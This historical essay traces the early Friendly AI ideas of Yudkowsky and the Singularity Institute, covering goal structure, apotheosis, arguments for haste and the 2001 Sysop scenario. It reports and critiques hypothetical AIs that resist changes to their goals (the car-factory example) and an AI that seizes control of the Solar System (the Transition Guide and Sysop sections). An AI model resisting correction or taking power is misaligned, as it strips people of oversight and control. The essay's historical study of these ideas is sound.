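# Friendly AI in the early AI-risk community: what success was supposed to look like

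## Where the term Friendly AI came from and what it meant

Friendly AI means artificial intelligence whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, brought the term into use in 2000 and 2001 through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he co-founded to build such a machine. The capital F marks a technical term, because a Friendly AI need not be warm or sociable. A small group of writers used the term when they discussed how to make smarter-than-human machines safe and what good such machines might do, until "alignment" began to replace it in 2014.

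### The mailing lists of the 1990s

The group took shape on email lists. An important early one belonged to the Extropians, who held that technology would let people overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain, an outlook more broadly called transhumanism. In *Sites*, a message to the Extropians, the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page with an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a Singularitarian list opened in March 1999, and SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", in February 2000. SL4 subscribers discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival.

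Members of these lists shared ideas that most outsiders had never encountered. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. He pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task would also surpass them at designing machines. Its successor would be better still at design, and the cycle could run far past the human level. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word Singularity for the arrival of such minds, after which he thought prediction would fail. *Timeline of AI safety* lists both men among those who moved the subject from fiction to scientific speculation. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the Institute's book-length treatment of Friendly AI, defined the Singularity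 as the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which would end some fifty thousand years in which human intelligence had been the only kind.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines to build objects atom by atom. He calculated that even a crude version would allow a one-kilogram computer with 10^12 processors, each performing 10^9 operations a second, for a total of 10^21. Yudkowsky compared this with the brain, whose 10^14 synapses, firing 200 times a second, give 2 × 10^16 operations a second, which he rounded up to 10^17. The computer would then have about ten thousand times the brain's raw speed. Drexler based his calculations on designs, without a working machine to measure. His designs also included factories that could copy themselves in less than an hour, an ability that both promised material plenty and frightened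 people. Yudkowsky thought that runaway replicators could turn the biosphere to dust within days, though he considered deliberate weapons a more likely danger than accidents.

An upload is a human mind that runs on a computer instead of a brain. A scanner would record the neurons and their connections in enough detail for a program to reproduce what they do. On the transhumanist view, the person would carry on inside the machine and could live without ageing. An uploaded person, rather than an AI, might also become the first superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to go first, even if a working uploading device was available, because its makers could test it harder than anyone could test a person. For instance, they could check that it still chose well with half its mind switched off and false information coming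 in.

A seed AI is a program built to understand and improve its own design. Yudkowsky saw a crude forerunner in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that consisted mostly of rules of thumb. Some of those rules rewrote other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. Eurisko had no general intelligence and never went into runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected that a real seed AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or hours, which he called a hard takeoff. He considered this both the most likely outcome and the one to prepare for.

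### The founding of the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s Yudkowsky saw no need for a theory of Friendliness, because he expected a superintelligence to discover the right morality by itself. He reconstructed his 1997 argument in a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, then all outcomes are worth the same and no choice matters, so we can ignore that possibility and act as if life has a meaning. Since philosophers had failed to find that meaning, somebody should build a mind that could. In his view, anyone who objected that this mind might wipe out humanity was either saying that extinction was right or admitting that nothing was.

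Yudkowsky later found many flaws in this reasoning. The worst was an assumption he hadn't noticed making, that a logical argument able to compel any mind would be what people mean by "right". If that assumption is wrong, a very intelligent machine might learn everything about human morality and still have no reason to act on it, so its makers would have to set its goals themselves.

Yudkowsky founded the Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the Institute's tax form gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This remained its purpose until 2006. So the founders meant to build a Friendly AI soon. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the subject, reports that the Institute believed true AI was possible within ten years, and concedes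 that this was not a conservative view.

The theory of Friendly AI came after the organisation. In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on a paper about how to program a transhuman AI and began what he expected to be a small supplement on Friendliness. In April 2001 he told the Extropians that the supplement had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June 2001.

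### The definition

The document defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that have advanced far enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Ordinary software falls outside the definition because it makes no such plans. The definition covers only outward behaviour, so a designer may copy the human instincts for friendship or use a different mechanism. It also requires benefit as well as safety, so a machine that sat idle would not be Friendly, even though it would harm nobody.

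What counts as a benefit is harder to settle. Yudkowsky wrote that if you ask twenty futurists, you get twenty answers. He thought that some of the disagreement was about facts, and imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side causes fewer and send the cars there. He admitted that he could think of no interesting real dispute that people argue purely on factual grounds.

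For the rest, Yudkowsky relied on individual choice. His usual summary of the aim included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The important word is "involuntary", because death might be wrong only insofar as somebody does not want to die. A Friendly AI should not inflict these things on anyone, should try to address them where it finds them, and should try to fulfil people's requests. He called this volition-based Friendliness. In 2001 he used "volition" to mean a person's own will or consent, and in 2004 he gave the word a more demanding sense.

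The definition covers every AI that can plan, no matter how capable it is. Transistors are much faster than neurons, owners can add hardware, and a seed AI can rewrite itself, so a machine that its programmers understood one week might be far beyond them the next. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI remains fairly unintelligent or believes something false. He also assumed that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

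Yudkowsky compared the problem with planning a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much as expected, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A bridge that carries tanks will also carry a minivan, and an AI that stays Friendly with nanotechnology at its command can probably run a city's traffic lights, but it isn't safe to assume the reverse. The number of people at risk was another reason to prepare for the more powerful AI. A bad traffic controller endangers a few million people, and a bad superintelligence endangers several billion, roughly a thousand times as many. By expected harm alone, a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence therefore deserves as much preparation as a certainty of the traffic controller. Yudkowsky was not willing to follow this arithmetic strictly, but he thought planners should weigh a scenario's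 stakes along with its probability.

### What an AI wants and how it holds its goals

Yudkowsky thought that starting with a list of rules for a well-behaved machine, as Isaac Asimov did in his robot stories and most people do, was "worse than useless" without a theory of how the AI would learn its values and why it would want to. He called the beliefs and values by which an AI decides particular cases "content", its ability to learn them "acquisition", and whatever makes it want to learn them and accept correction "structure". An AI clever enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning, but it would not automatically apply that ability to its own goals. He considered getting it to do so the one problem unique to Friendly AI.

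The Institute's short introduction explains the difficulty using the example of an AI in a car factory. Its programmers give it a fixed final goal of painting cars green, but the factory later needs red ones. The AI predicts that if it accepts the change, it will paint cars red and there will be fewer green cars. That outcome is worse according to its current goal, so it resists. For the same reason, it resists any attempt to make its goals easier to change. The programmers will overcome this resistance while the AI is still like an infant, but they may not be able to later.

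The proposed remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as hypotheses. It would treat "paint the cars green" as a probable guess about what it ought to do, and would know that its only reason for the guess was that the programmers had said so. If they then said "red", it would take that as new evidence and revise the guess, just as it would revise a belief that the sky is blue if somebody mentioned the night. Such an AI could rewrite its own goals but would not want to corrupt them. Yudkowsky compared it to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but declined because he cared about the people he would have hurt.

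Yudkowsky put structure ahead of content because he was nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes. An AI that wants correction can recover from a wrong value, but one without that wish will keep any error its makers overlooked, even if its values are otherwise excellent. He thought that with a good enough structure, a person who answered the AI's questions on gut instinct might end up with the same Friendly AI as an expert would, though he stressed the "might".

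The early account of the problem has held up better than the proposed solution. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to protect that goal, and researchers still work on this problem. The solution was only a written proposal. *What is Friendly AI?* estimated that making an AI Friendly would take a small fraction of the effort needed to make an AI at all, but cited no experiment or working program in support. Yudkowsky later declared all his work dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

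### Why success was part of the argument

*Creating Friendly AI* states near its beginning that success in Friendly AI can have positive consequences that are "arbitrarily large", and that the negative consequences of failure are arbitrarily large as well. Taken literally, this means that a sufficiently powerful AI could produce more good or harm than any amount one could name. The AI's power and the length of time considered determine the size of the effect, and the AI's Friendliness determines whether the effect is good or bad. The claim includes no estimate of how likely either result is, and it depends on the assumption that any limit on an AI's power is too high to matter.

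Yudkowsky defended the Institute's plan by arguing that trying hard to develop Friendly AI was safer than waiting, developing something else first or leaving the field alone. Building no AI would be the obvious policy if AI were the only danger, but he expected other dangers to arrive in any case, above all military nanotechnology, which he called the "deadline" for AI. He reasoned that a Friendly superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to help anyone build one.

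That conclusion depends on what the machine would do, so the proposal had to describe what success would look like. Yudkowsky called the hoped-for first Friendly superintelligence a Transition Guide, because it would develop nanotechnology safely and lead humanity through the Singularity. In 2000 he had already spoken of apotheosis, unlimited life and growth for every person. The 2001 document added the Sysop, a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System.

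The early texts described success and failure as equally large, but Yudkowsky's own expectations leaned toward success. In 2001 he hoped to look back one day on a clean and easy win, with plenty of safety margin. The early texts contain explicit warnings, but in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he recalled that even after he took up Friendly AI, he had not emotionally believed that failure was possible, any more than a teenager without a seat belt believes in car accidents. That changed only in late 2002.

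### The early community and the change of name

The circle was small and often argued. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, took its concerns into academic philosophy at Oxford. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, and Drexler both praised *Creating Friendly AI* in comments printed at its front. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had his own proposals for safe AI and disputed Yudkowsky's. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his exchange with Yudkowsky on the question. Anna Salamon joined the Institute as a researcher some years after its founding and later led the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches methods of clear thinking. Luke Muehlhauser, executive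 director from 2011 to 2015, moved the Institute from public outreach towards technical research.

During his tenure the Institute dropped its old vocabulary. In December 2012 it sold its name and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A participant in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* reports that MIRI's drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same person remembered that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, had suggested the word. Another participant later asked Russell, who said that he had not coined it.

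The new name, "AI alignment", took several years to spread. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it from an essay by Russell in November 2014 to Yudkowsky in 2015 and the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016, and reports that it became widely used only after a newsletter and a web forum adopted it in 2018. The meaning also changed. "Friendly" had meant beneficial to humanity, and in its 2014 agenda MIRI still called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. By July 2016, MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators".

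## The 2000 promise of apotheosis: endless growth for every human being

The grandest early description of success appeared in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) on 1 January 2000, nearly seven months before the Singularity Institute was founded. The text defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works toward it. Four of its principles are part of this definition. The others, including apotheosis, are opinions that Yudkowsky thought most Singularitarians shared but that a Singularitarian could reject. He revised the text in April 2001, so it mixes ideas from before and after he took up Friendly AI.

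### What each person would gain

Apotheosis ordinarily means raising a human being to the rank of a god. Yudkowsky used the word for "the prospect of endless growth for every human being", by which he meant growth in intelligence and strength of personality as well as length of life. He thought neither freedom from pain nor endless physical pleasure would be enough. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted an earlier draft in which he said he wouldn't object to a few thousand years of such pleasure, but that it would eventually get boring. He wanted "life without bound, without end", and considered a billion years too little.

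He did not commit to a method. Some Singularitarians, he wrote, expected machines to turn the planet's mass into tiny computers and upload every person into a private paradise. Others expected only very fast economic growth, which would end poverty and hunger. He thought the choice between such forecasts should make little difference to how Singularitarians directed their efforts.

Unless earlier versions of a person were somehow preserved, it is doubtful that the person who began to grow without limit would be the one who received the endless life. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, considered a future in which people become more and more intelligent until nothing remains of the old personality. He suggested that superintelligences might keep an archive in which earlier versions of each person would go on living as active programs. He thought this future unlikely, but probably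 the most fun for a human being.

By Yudkowsky's definition, a Singularitarian wanted everybody to share the outcome. Someone who hoped to become the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind was a posthumanist instead. You could "be in it for the godhood", provided you believed that godhood was available to everyone else. Yudkowsky also expected everyone to share the outcome, though he presented this as his personal opinion and allowed that the facts might show otherwise. He reasoned that the forces involved would be so much greater than the differences between people that they would affect everyone alike, as a tidal wave does when it washes across a pond. But a superintelligence, unlike a tidal wave, acts on goals, and somebody could give it a goal that favours one person or one country.

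He also said he could face the reality of child abuse, death, old age, poverty, torture, tyranny and "any other ugliness you care to name" because he was working to stop all of it permanently.

### How firmly he promised it

Yudkowsky followed the word "Permanently" with a disclaimer: "It's not a promise. It can never be a promise." He offered unhappy people the hope that somebody was working on their behalf. Although he would not promise the result, he treated the power to achieve it as certain, writing a few lines later that "we will have that knowledge and that power".

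Yudkowsky also accepted that apotheosis might be unattainable. In the most common version of that future, the superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, and "we get broken up into spare atoms". He was troubled, too, that astronomers see no signs of other intelligent species, as they should if such species tend to arise and spread. He could not think of any fate for such a species, from complete transcendence to a Singularity that fizzled, that would explain this. He called apotheosis "definitely a possibility" but gave no probability for it.

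He also refused, on moral grounds, to hope for an apotheosis that went against "the ultimate good", by which he meant an objective moral truth. He hoped the ultimate good would turn out to be apotheosis, and if no such truth existed, he would choose apotheosis for himself. But he thought that if superintelligences destroyed humanity, they might be right to do so, and that people wise enough to understand the matter would agree.

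Quoting only the passage on endless life therefore misrepresents him, because it leaves out his reservations. But those reservations all concern whether apotheosis would or should happen, and he did not scale down the prize itself. His talk of a Grand Prize and godhood invited the later comparison with religion.

### The argument for haste

Yudkowsky used the number of people dying as an argument against delaying the Singularity. "Every day, 150,000 humans die," he wrote. At that rate, each year of delay would mean about 55 million deaths, though he didn't calculate the yearly figure himself. He argued that even if people could leave the Singularity to a later generation, that generation would face the same options, and many people already alive would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive "right up to Apotheosis".

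He combined this with his argument that AI had to arrive before military nanotechnology, which he expected to lead inevitably to a short global war. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) therefore set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI, with 2005 preferred. These dates were his estimate of the deadline, not of when a seed AI was most likely to arrive.

The plan began with an open-source AI architecture that volunteers would help write. Companies would use it first for dull work, such as finding errors in software, and the savings would pay for an industry that improved the AI further. A non-profit institute would then fund the final seed AI and rent the supercomputers to run it. After founding the Institute in 2000, Yudkowsky declared much of this plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team might be able to build the AI.

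The plan's standard of success was much lower than apotheosis. It required at least one transhuman, a being smarter than any person, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure meant an event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. A war with billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". On a strict reading of these definitions, an AI that killed everybody and carried on alone would not count as a failure, since intelligent life would remain. Yudkowsky added, however, that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible.

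In the Principles, he opposed slowing nanotechnology down, even though he saw it as the danger. He argued that a ban in the Western democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would make it easier to pass laws against AI. He also feared a feud among technologists. For every person who trusted AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another who felt the reverse, and the two could spend the available time sabotaging each other.

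### Checking the sum

The 55 million people who die each year count as victims of delay only if the machine would have saved them. If it has a one-in-ten chance of going well, a year's delay loses 5.5 million lives on average, and the other nine in ten outcomes may include the death of everyone.

A simple calculation shows how much extra risk the deaths could justify. Suppose that an AI started in 2000, when six billion people were alive, has a chance *p* of bringing apotheosis and otherwise kills everybody. On average, *p* × 6 billion people reach apotheosis. If its makers instead wait a year and use the time to raise the chance by *q*, 55 million people die in the meantime, and the average becomes (*p* + *q*) × 5.945 billion. The two averages are equal when *q* is about 0.0092 × *p*. If *p* is one half, waiting a year saves lives on average if it raises the chance by more than half a percentage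 point. Waiting ten years would need to raise it by about five points.

So the argument from daily deaths favours speed if the makers would learn almost nothing by waiting, but it favours waiting if a year of work makes the machine even slightly safer. This calculation counts only people already alive. If future generations count as well, the safety improvement needed to justify waiting shrinks almost to nothing, a point Bostrom developed in 2003.

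Other dangers move the result back towards haste. If each year of waiting also brings a chance *r* that a nanotechnological war kills everybody, the year must improve the odds by roughly *p* × (0.0092 + *r*) to be worthwhile. All the world's deaths therefore count about as much in the decision as a yearly extinction risk of 0.9%. Yudkowsky feared a much larger risk than that, so the deadline was the main reason for speed, even though the deaths gave the case its emotional force. The deadline turned out to be wrong, as neither seed AI nor nanotechnological weapons existed in 2010.

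Yudkowsky (1998) said in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that his dedication hardly changed as the chances of survival, or of life having a meaning, varied between 0% and 90%. That position makes sense only given what he then believed about morality.

### Morality without a programmer

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" called for reaching the Singularity as fast as possible but offered no utopia. In his announcement, he said the essay explained "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity", because people could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves.

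Yudkowsky did explain in the essay why the event might come suddenly. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AIs do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. This assumes that factories and experiments speed up as much as the AIs' thinking does.

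The essay's advice did not require anyone to give these minds good values. Two weeks later, in a message titled *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) explained why he thought this was unnecessary. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. You cross the room to get a tissue, and you want the tissue to stop your nose itching. If you keep asking why, you usually arrive at a goal that evolution or your upbringing gave you without justification. Yudkowsky defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself. If such a goal existed, he reasoned, it would hold for every mind, just as an explanation of consciousness would.

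He then argued that a Power, his word for a mind far above the human level, would automatically question all its goals and so arrive at the idea of this ultimate goal. Until it found the answer, it would make the search its goal. He warned against building in fixed rules like Asimov's laws of robotics, because they might backfire badly. He concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

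A mind may well ask what its goals are for, but the argument doesn't show that the question has an answer, or that a mind that finds none will keep looking. It might keep the goals it started with, as people generally keep their taste for sugar after learning that it came from evolution.

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had become less confident that humanity would survive. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race. He argued that humanity would die out eventually anyway, and that dying out while "giving birth to something greater" might not be so horrible.

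In the Principles he called this outcome a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction. Even if people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, he wrote, creating one might still be a goal all humanity could share. He thought dying for something better was "significantly less pointless" than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He still considered a Shiva-Singularity much less attractive than apotheosis.

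This fits badly with the argument from daily deaths. If 150,000 deaths a day are terrible enough that delay is unacceptable, the death of six billion people at once is terrible too. Yudkowsky could accept it only by supposing that the superintelligence would be better than humanity by a standard that humanity ought to recognise, because otherwise nothing good would offset the deaths.

### Friendly AI as a fallback

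Yudkowsky began to doubt the supposition in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalled thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them, even if life had no meaning. His first answer was that nothing is right in a meaningless world, so respecting their wishes would not be right either.

Yudkowsky saw a practical problem with this answer. People who wanted to live regardless had a reason to oppose his project and back one that would respect their wish, and this conflict could obstruct his work even if life did have a meaning. He thought especially of his funder Brian Atkins, who would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky felt that a person who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it. He therefore asked how a programmer could write a fallback morality into a machine, in case superintelligences did not derive their own motives from pure logic. That question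 led to the work on Friendly AI. He remembered the problem as a small flaw in a theory he otherwise considered perfect.

The fallback did not immediately slow Yudkowsky down. In 2001, according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he still regarded Friendly AI as insurance against an unlikely event. He wrote in the revised Principles that it was "probably true" that superintelligent meant "super-ethical", and that the only unknown was whether such ethics would resemble human kindness. He had dropped the open-source project but intended to start programming as soon as the Institute could afford it. Having a fallback made it easier to admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20% chance. He later regretted this gradual retreat, because each small concession gave him time to find new reasons for the old plan.

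He wrote these recollections about six years after the last of the events, and admitted he was unsure of their order and even their years. Messages from the time support the outline but contradict one detail. He remembered assuming that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger", but in 1998 he had described the danger plainly and called it acceptable.

The belief collapsed in 2002, while he was trying to write a science-fiction story. As he told it in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), the plot involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does so an optimisation process. Such a process needs neither wisdom nor any judgement about whether its target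 is worthwhile, and it would steer the future towards a different target just as effectively. He therefore no longer had grounds to expect that a superintelligence would treat all people alike, since its treatment of them would depend on its target.

He then looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, to the extent the design was coherent, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. A machine that is still looking for its ultimate goal has reason to collect whatever would serve any goal, and it never stops collecting if there is no ultimate goal to find.

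That discovery also ended his case for haste. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled looking back at his careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, in which he had claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake. He had also argued that less careful projects would win if he delayed to work on safety. He now decided that he should have refused to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. People were still dying at the same rate, but building a machine to the 1997 design a year sooner would have saved none of them, because its *p* in the calculation above was zero.

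## The 2001 Sysop scenario: an AI as operating system of the Solar System

In 2001, a year before he stopped believing that superintelligences would be good by nature, Yudkowsky spent about eight pages of *Creating Friendly AI* describing what a Friendly one might do with its power. The description centres on a machine he called the Sysop, which he defined as a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". "Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who ran a shared computer or a dial-up bulletin board. A computer's operating system lets each program use its own memory freely, but returns an error if the program tries to overwrite another's. The Sysop would manage all the matter in the Solar System on the same principle.

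### How the Transition Guide would take over

The Transition Guide, the first Friendly superintelligence, would begin by deciding whether to take power. Yudkowsky thought it should take power. He argued that people fear powerful rulers because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse power, and that a mind with a different origin need not share this tendency. He therefore saw no good reason for the Guide not to pursue superintelligence and as much material power as it could get, as fast as possible. He said this conclusion depended strictly on the premise that power corrupts only humans, and he wanted the AI to be able to judge that premise for itself. But even if the premise is true, an AI with a mistake in its goals could do as much harm as a corrupt one.

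He then sketched four steps. The Guide would create nanotechnology by whatever route took the least physical time, possibly starting with proteins ordered from commercial laboratories. It would then build a Sysop or turn itself into one. The Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines. Finally, it would let every living person choose between uploading, with "a six-billionth share of the Solar System", and staying on Old Earth, perhaps only long enough to decide.

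The sweep would happen before people were offered the chance to become uploads. They could decline the offer, but they would have no choice about the Sysop, which would keep a presence on Earth to stop the people there from harming one another. Yudkowsky hoped this presence would be "utterly unobtrusive".

The equal shares addressed a common worry that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity. He wrote that a superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own".

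### The size of a share

Yudkowsky did not work out how much each person would get. Dividing the planets' combined mass of about 2.7 × 10^27 kilograms among six billion people would give each person about 4 × 10^17 kilograms, the mass of a ball of rock some 70 kilometres across. Most of this share would be hydrogen and helium, because Jupiter and Saturn hold more than nine-tenths of the planets' mass. The four rocky planets would supply only about 2 × 10^15 kilograms per person. If the Sysop also divided the Sun's output, each person would receive about 6 × 10^16 watts, thousands of times the power that all humanity used in 2001.

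Equal shares would be hard to maintain because uploads could copy themselves. Suppose the Sysop redivided the Solar System whenever a new person appeared. If one upload and all its copies kept copying themselves, 33 doublings would produce more than eight billion of them, and everybody else would lose over half their share. Yudkowsky described the result as humanity cloning itself into "abject poverty three subjective seconds after the Singularity". Drexler had already raised this problem in *Engines of Creation*.

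He proposed dividing the matter once, among the people alive at the time, and keeping track of property from then on. Anyone who created a new person would have to give them at least a Minimum Living Space. This might be enough computing power to run a transhuman mind at full speed, with room for new memories, until the universe ended or mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri. If the minimum were a million tonnes, a share of 4 × 10^17 kilograms could support about 400 million people, so someone who kept copying themselves would have to stop after 28 doublings.

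This rule protects everyone else from the copier, but the copies could start with a tiny fraction of what the first owners had. Yudkowsky offered the rule only to show that the problem was solvable, and suggested that new computing power might become available faster than anyone could make copies.

He called people who chose to stay human, with twentieth-century technology, "pedestrians", a term he borrowed from a supporter of the idea who went by Debbie the Roboteer. Pedestrians are slow, but they have rights and "you can't just run them over". He thought it fair to leave them the Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. That would require about 13 million people to stay if only the planets' mass counts, or 18,000 if the Sun's does too.

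### What the Sysop would refuse

The Sysop would do whatever people asked, including making them superintelligent, unless the request broke the rules of citizenship. Yudkowsky's examples of forbidden requests were killing somebody, using more than one's share of resources, and uploading a person against their will. The Sysop could become invisible to people who disliked supervision. They could reshape their own matter freely, but would get an "illegal operation" error if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful machine need not meddle.

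The rules would also protect minds that people created. In March 2001 Justin Corwin, a member of the mailing list, asked whether the Sysop would stop him from running an experiment in game theory. He would simulate a group of minds at or slightly below the human level, most of them would get hurt, and he would delete them all at the end. Yudkowsky replied by asking how Corwin would like to find out that he was a model in somebody's imagination and therefore had no rights. The Sysop would have to identify which computations are people to enforce such a rule, and nobody had a test for that.

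### The two arguments for a single ruler

Yudkowsky compared his scenario with *Diaspora*, a 1997 novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. Most people in the novel are uploads, called citizens, who live in "polises", computers a few metres across that may each hold trillions of people. A few robots roam the Solar System, and some biological humans remain on Earth, including "exuberants", who have altered their genes, and "statics", who have not. The polises are independent but at peace with one another. Yudkowsky objected that Egan never explained this peace. He argued that being free, immortal and rich does not in itself make people harmless, and that one aggressor is enough to start a war.

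He considered what would happen if every new seed AI founded its own polis. The outcome depends on whether attack or defence is stronger once technology reaches its limits, and he thought either could be.

If attack is stronger than defence, somebody will eventually build an aggressor. Yudkowsky compared this with turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Most of the new AIs would be good, and some would be evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one would attack and swallow everybody who lacked an impregnable defence.

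He gave no figures, but a simple calculation illustrates the argument. If each new AI independently has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is about 50% among 69 AIs and about 95% among 300 (1 − 0.99^300). Making AIs safer only delays this. At a risk of 0.1% each, the chance reaches 95% after about 3,000 AIs.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same for each new AI, however much the builders learn from earlier ones. It also assumes the risks are independent. If all 300 AIs shared one design, they might all be safe or all be dangerous, and the chance of an aggressor would stay closer to 1%. The calculation further assumes that new AIs keep arriving, although the existing superintelligences would have good reason to stop dangerous ones before they started. Finally, it assumes that the aggressor would win even if hundreds of older AIs combined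 against it.

Still, many rulers would be safer than one only if the other AIs were very good at defence. Suppose that a single Sysop also has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, and that nobody could then stop it. A world of 300 independent AIs would be equally safe only if they defeated about 299 of every 300 aggressors. This comparison favours the Sysop by treating the risk as settled at the start, when a ruler in charge for billions of years could go wrong at any point in that time.

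If defence is stronger, the polises are safe from one another, but outsiders cannot stop a tyrant who rules one. Yudkowsky imagined a "hell polis" whose rulers create and torture trillions of people. If one polis in a hundred turned out this way, 300 polises would probably include at least one.

A Sysop would avoid both problems by running underneath every community from the beginning. People could still run their own societies on top of it, as different programs run on one operating system, and it would intervene only when somebody tried to abuse another mind. Yudkowsky doubted the future would contain such recognisable societies, because they did not seem strange enough to be real.

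### A guess that programmers were not to build in

Yudkowsky presented the scenario as his personal opinion. He wrote that the Friendly AI, not its programmers, would choose between a Sysop and a set of independent polises, based on its values and on facts that nobody yet knew. It should choose independent polises if it found, for instance, that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that a Sysop would cause its opponents more frustration than hell polises would cause their victims. He also acknowledged that all these speculations might be as wrong as the best guesses of a million years ago.

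He also did not think success required a Sysop. He expected trustworthy AIs to make the world considerably calmer even without one, for example by working on defences against nanotechnological weapons while refusing to develop the weapons themselves.

These caveats make it unfair to call the scenario a blueprint. They also leave an enormous political decision to the AI. People would influence that decision only through the values the programmers had taught the AI and whatever it learned about people's wishes.

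### Liberty, drift and the cost of surveillance

Readers on the mailing lists objected at once. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) complained that the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with his own computing hardware, built by his own nanobots. Yudkowsky answered such complaints with a "Standing Challenge" to give a specific example of something that people ought to be free to do but a Sysop would forbid. "Having nanobots fully under my control" did not count, because the challenger had to say what the nanobots were for.

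The challenge was hard to meet, partly because it excluded what many objectors cared about. A slave whose master never refuses him anything still depends on the master's permission, and he may reasonably want to be free of it. When another reader said that nobody knew what a Sysop would forbid, Yudkowsky answered that the real question was to what extent you expected the Sysop to decide correctly.

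Jim Fehlinger, another reader, doubted that the Sysop would go on deciding correctly forever. It would have to keep enhancing itself to stay ahead of any alliance among its users, and it might change in some unforeseen way. He asked whether people could leave. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program the machine to rule. A Sysop was a Friendly superintelligence that had concluded that ruling was best, and it would stop if events proved it wrong. People could then leave without a Sysop if they wished, though he thought such a breakdown totally implausible. Atkins, the Institute's co-founder, added that people could get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was the most Friendly thing to do. Both answers hold only if the Sysop's values are still sound. Fehlinger was worried that they might not be, and a Sysop with unsound values would still be the one deciding whether to give up control.

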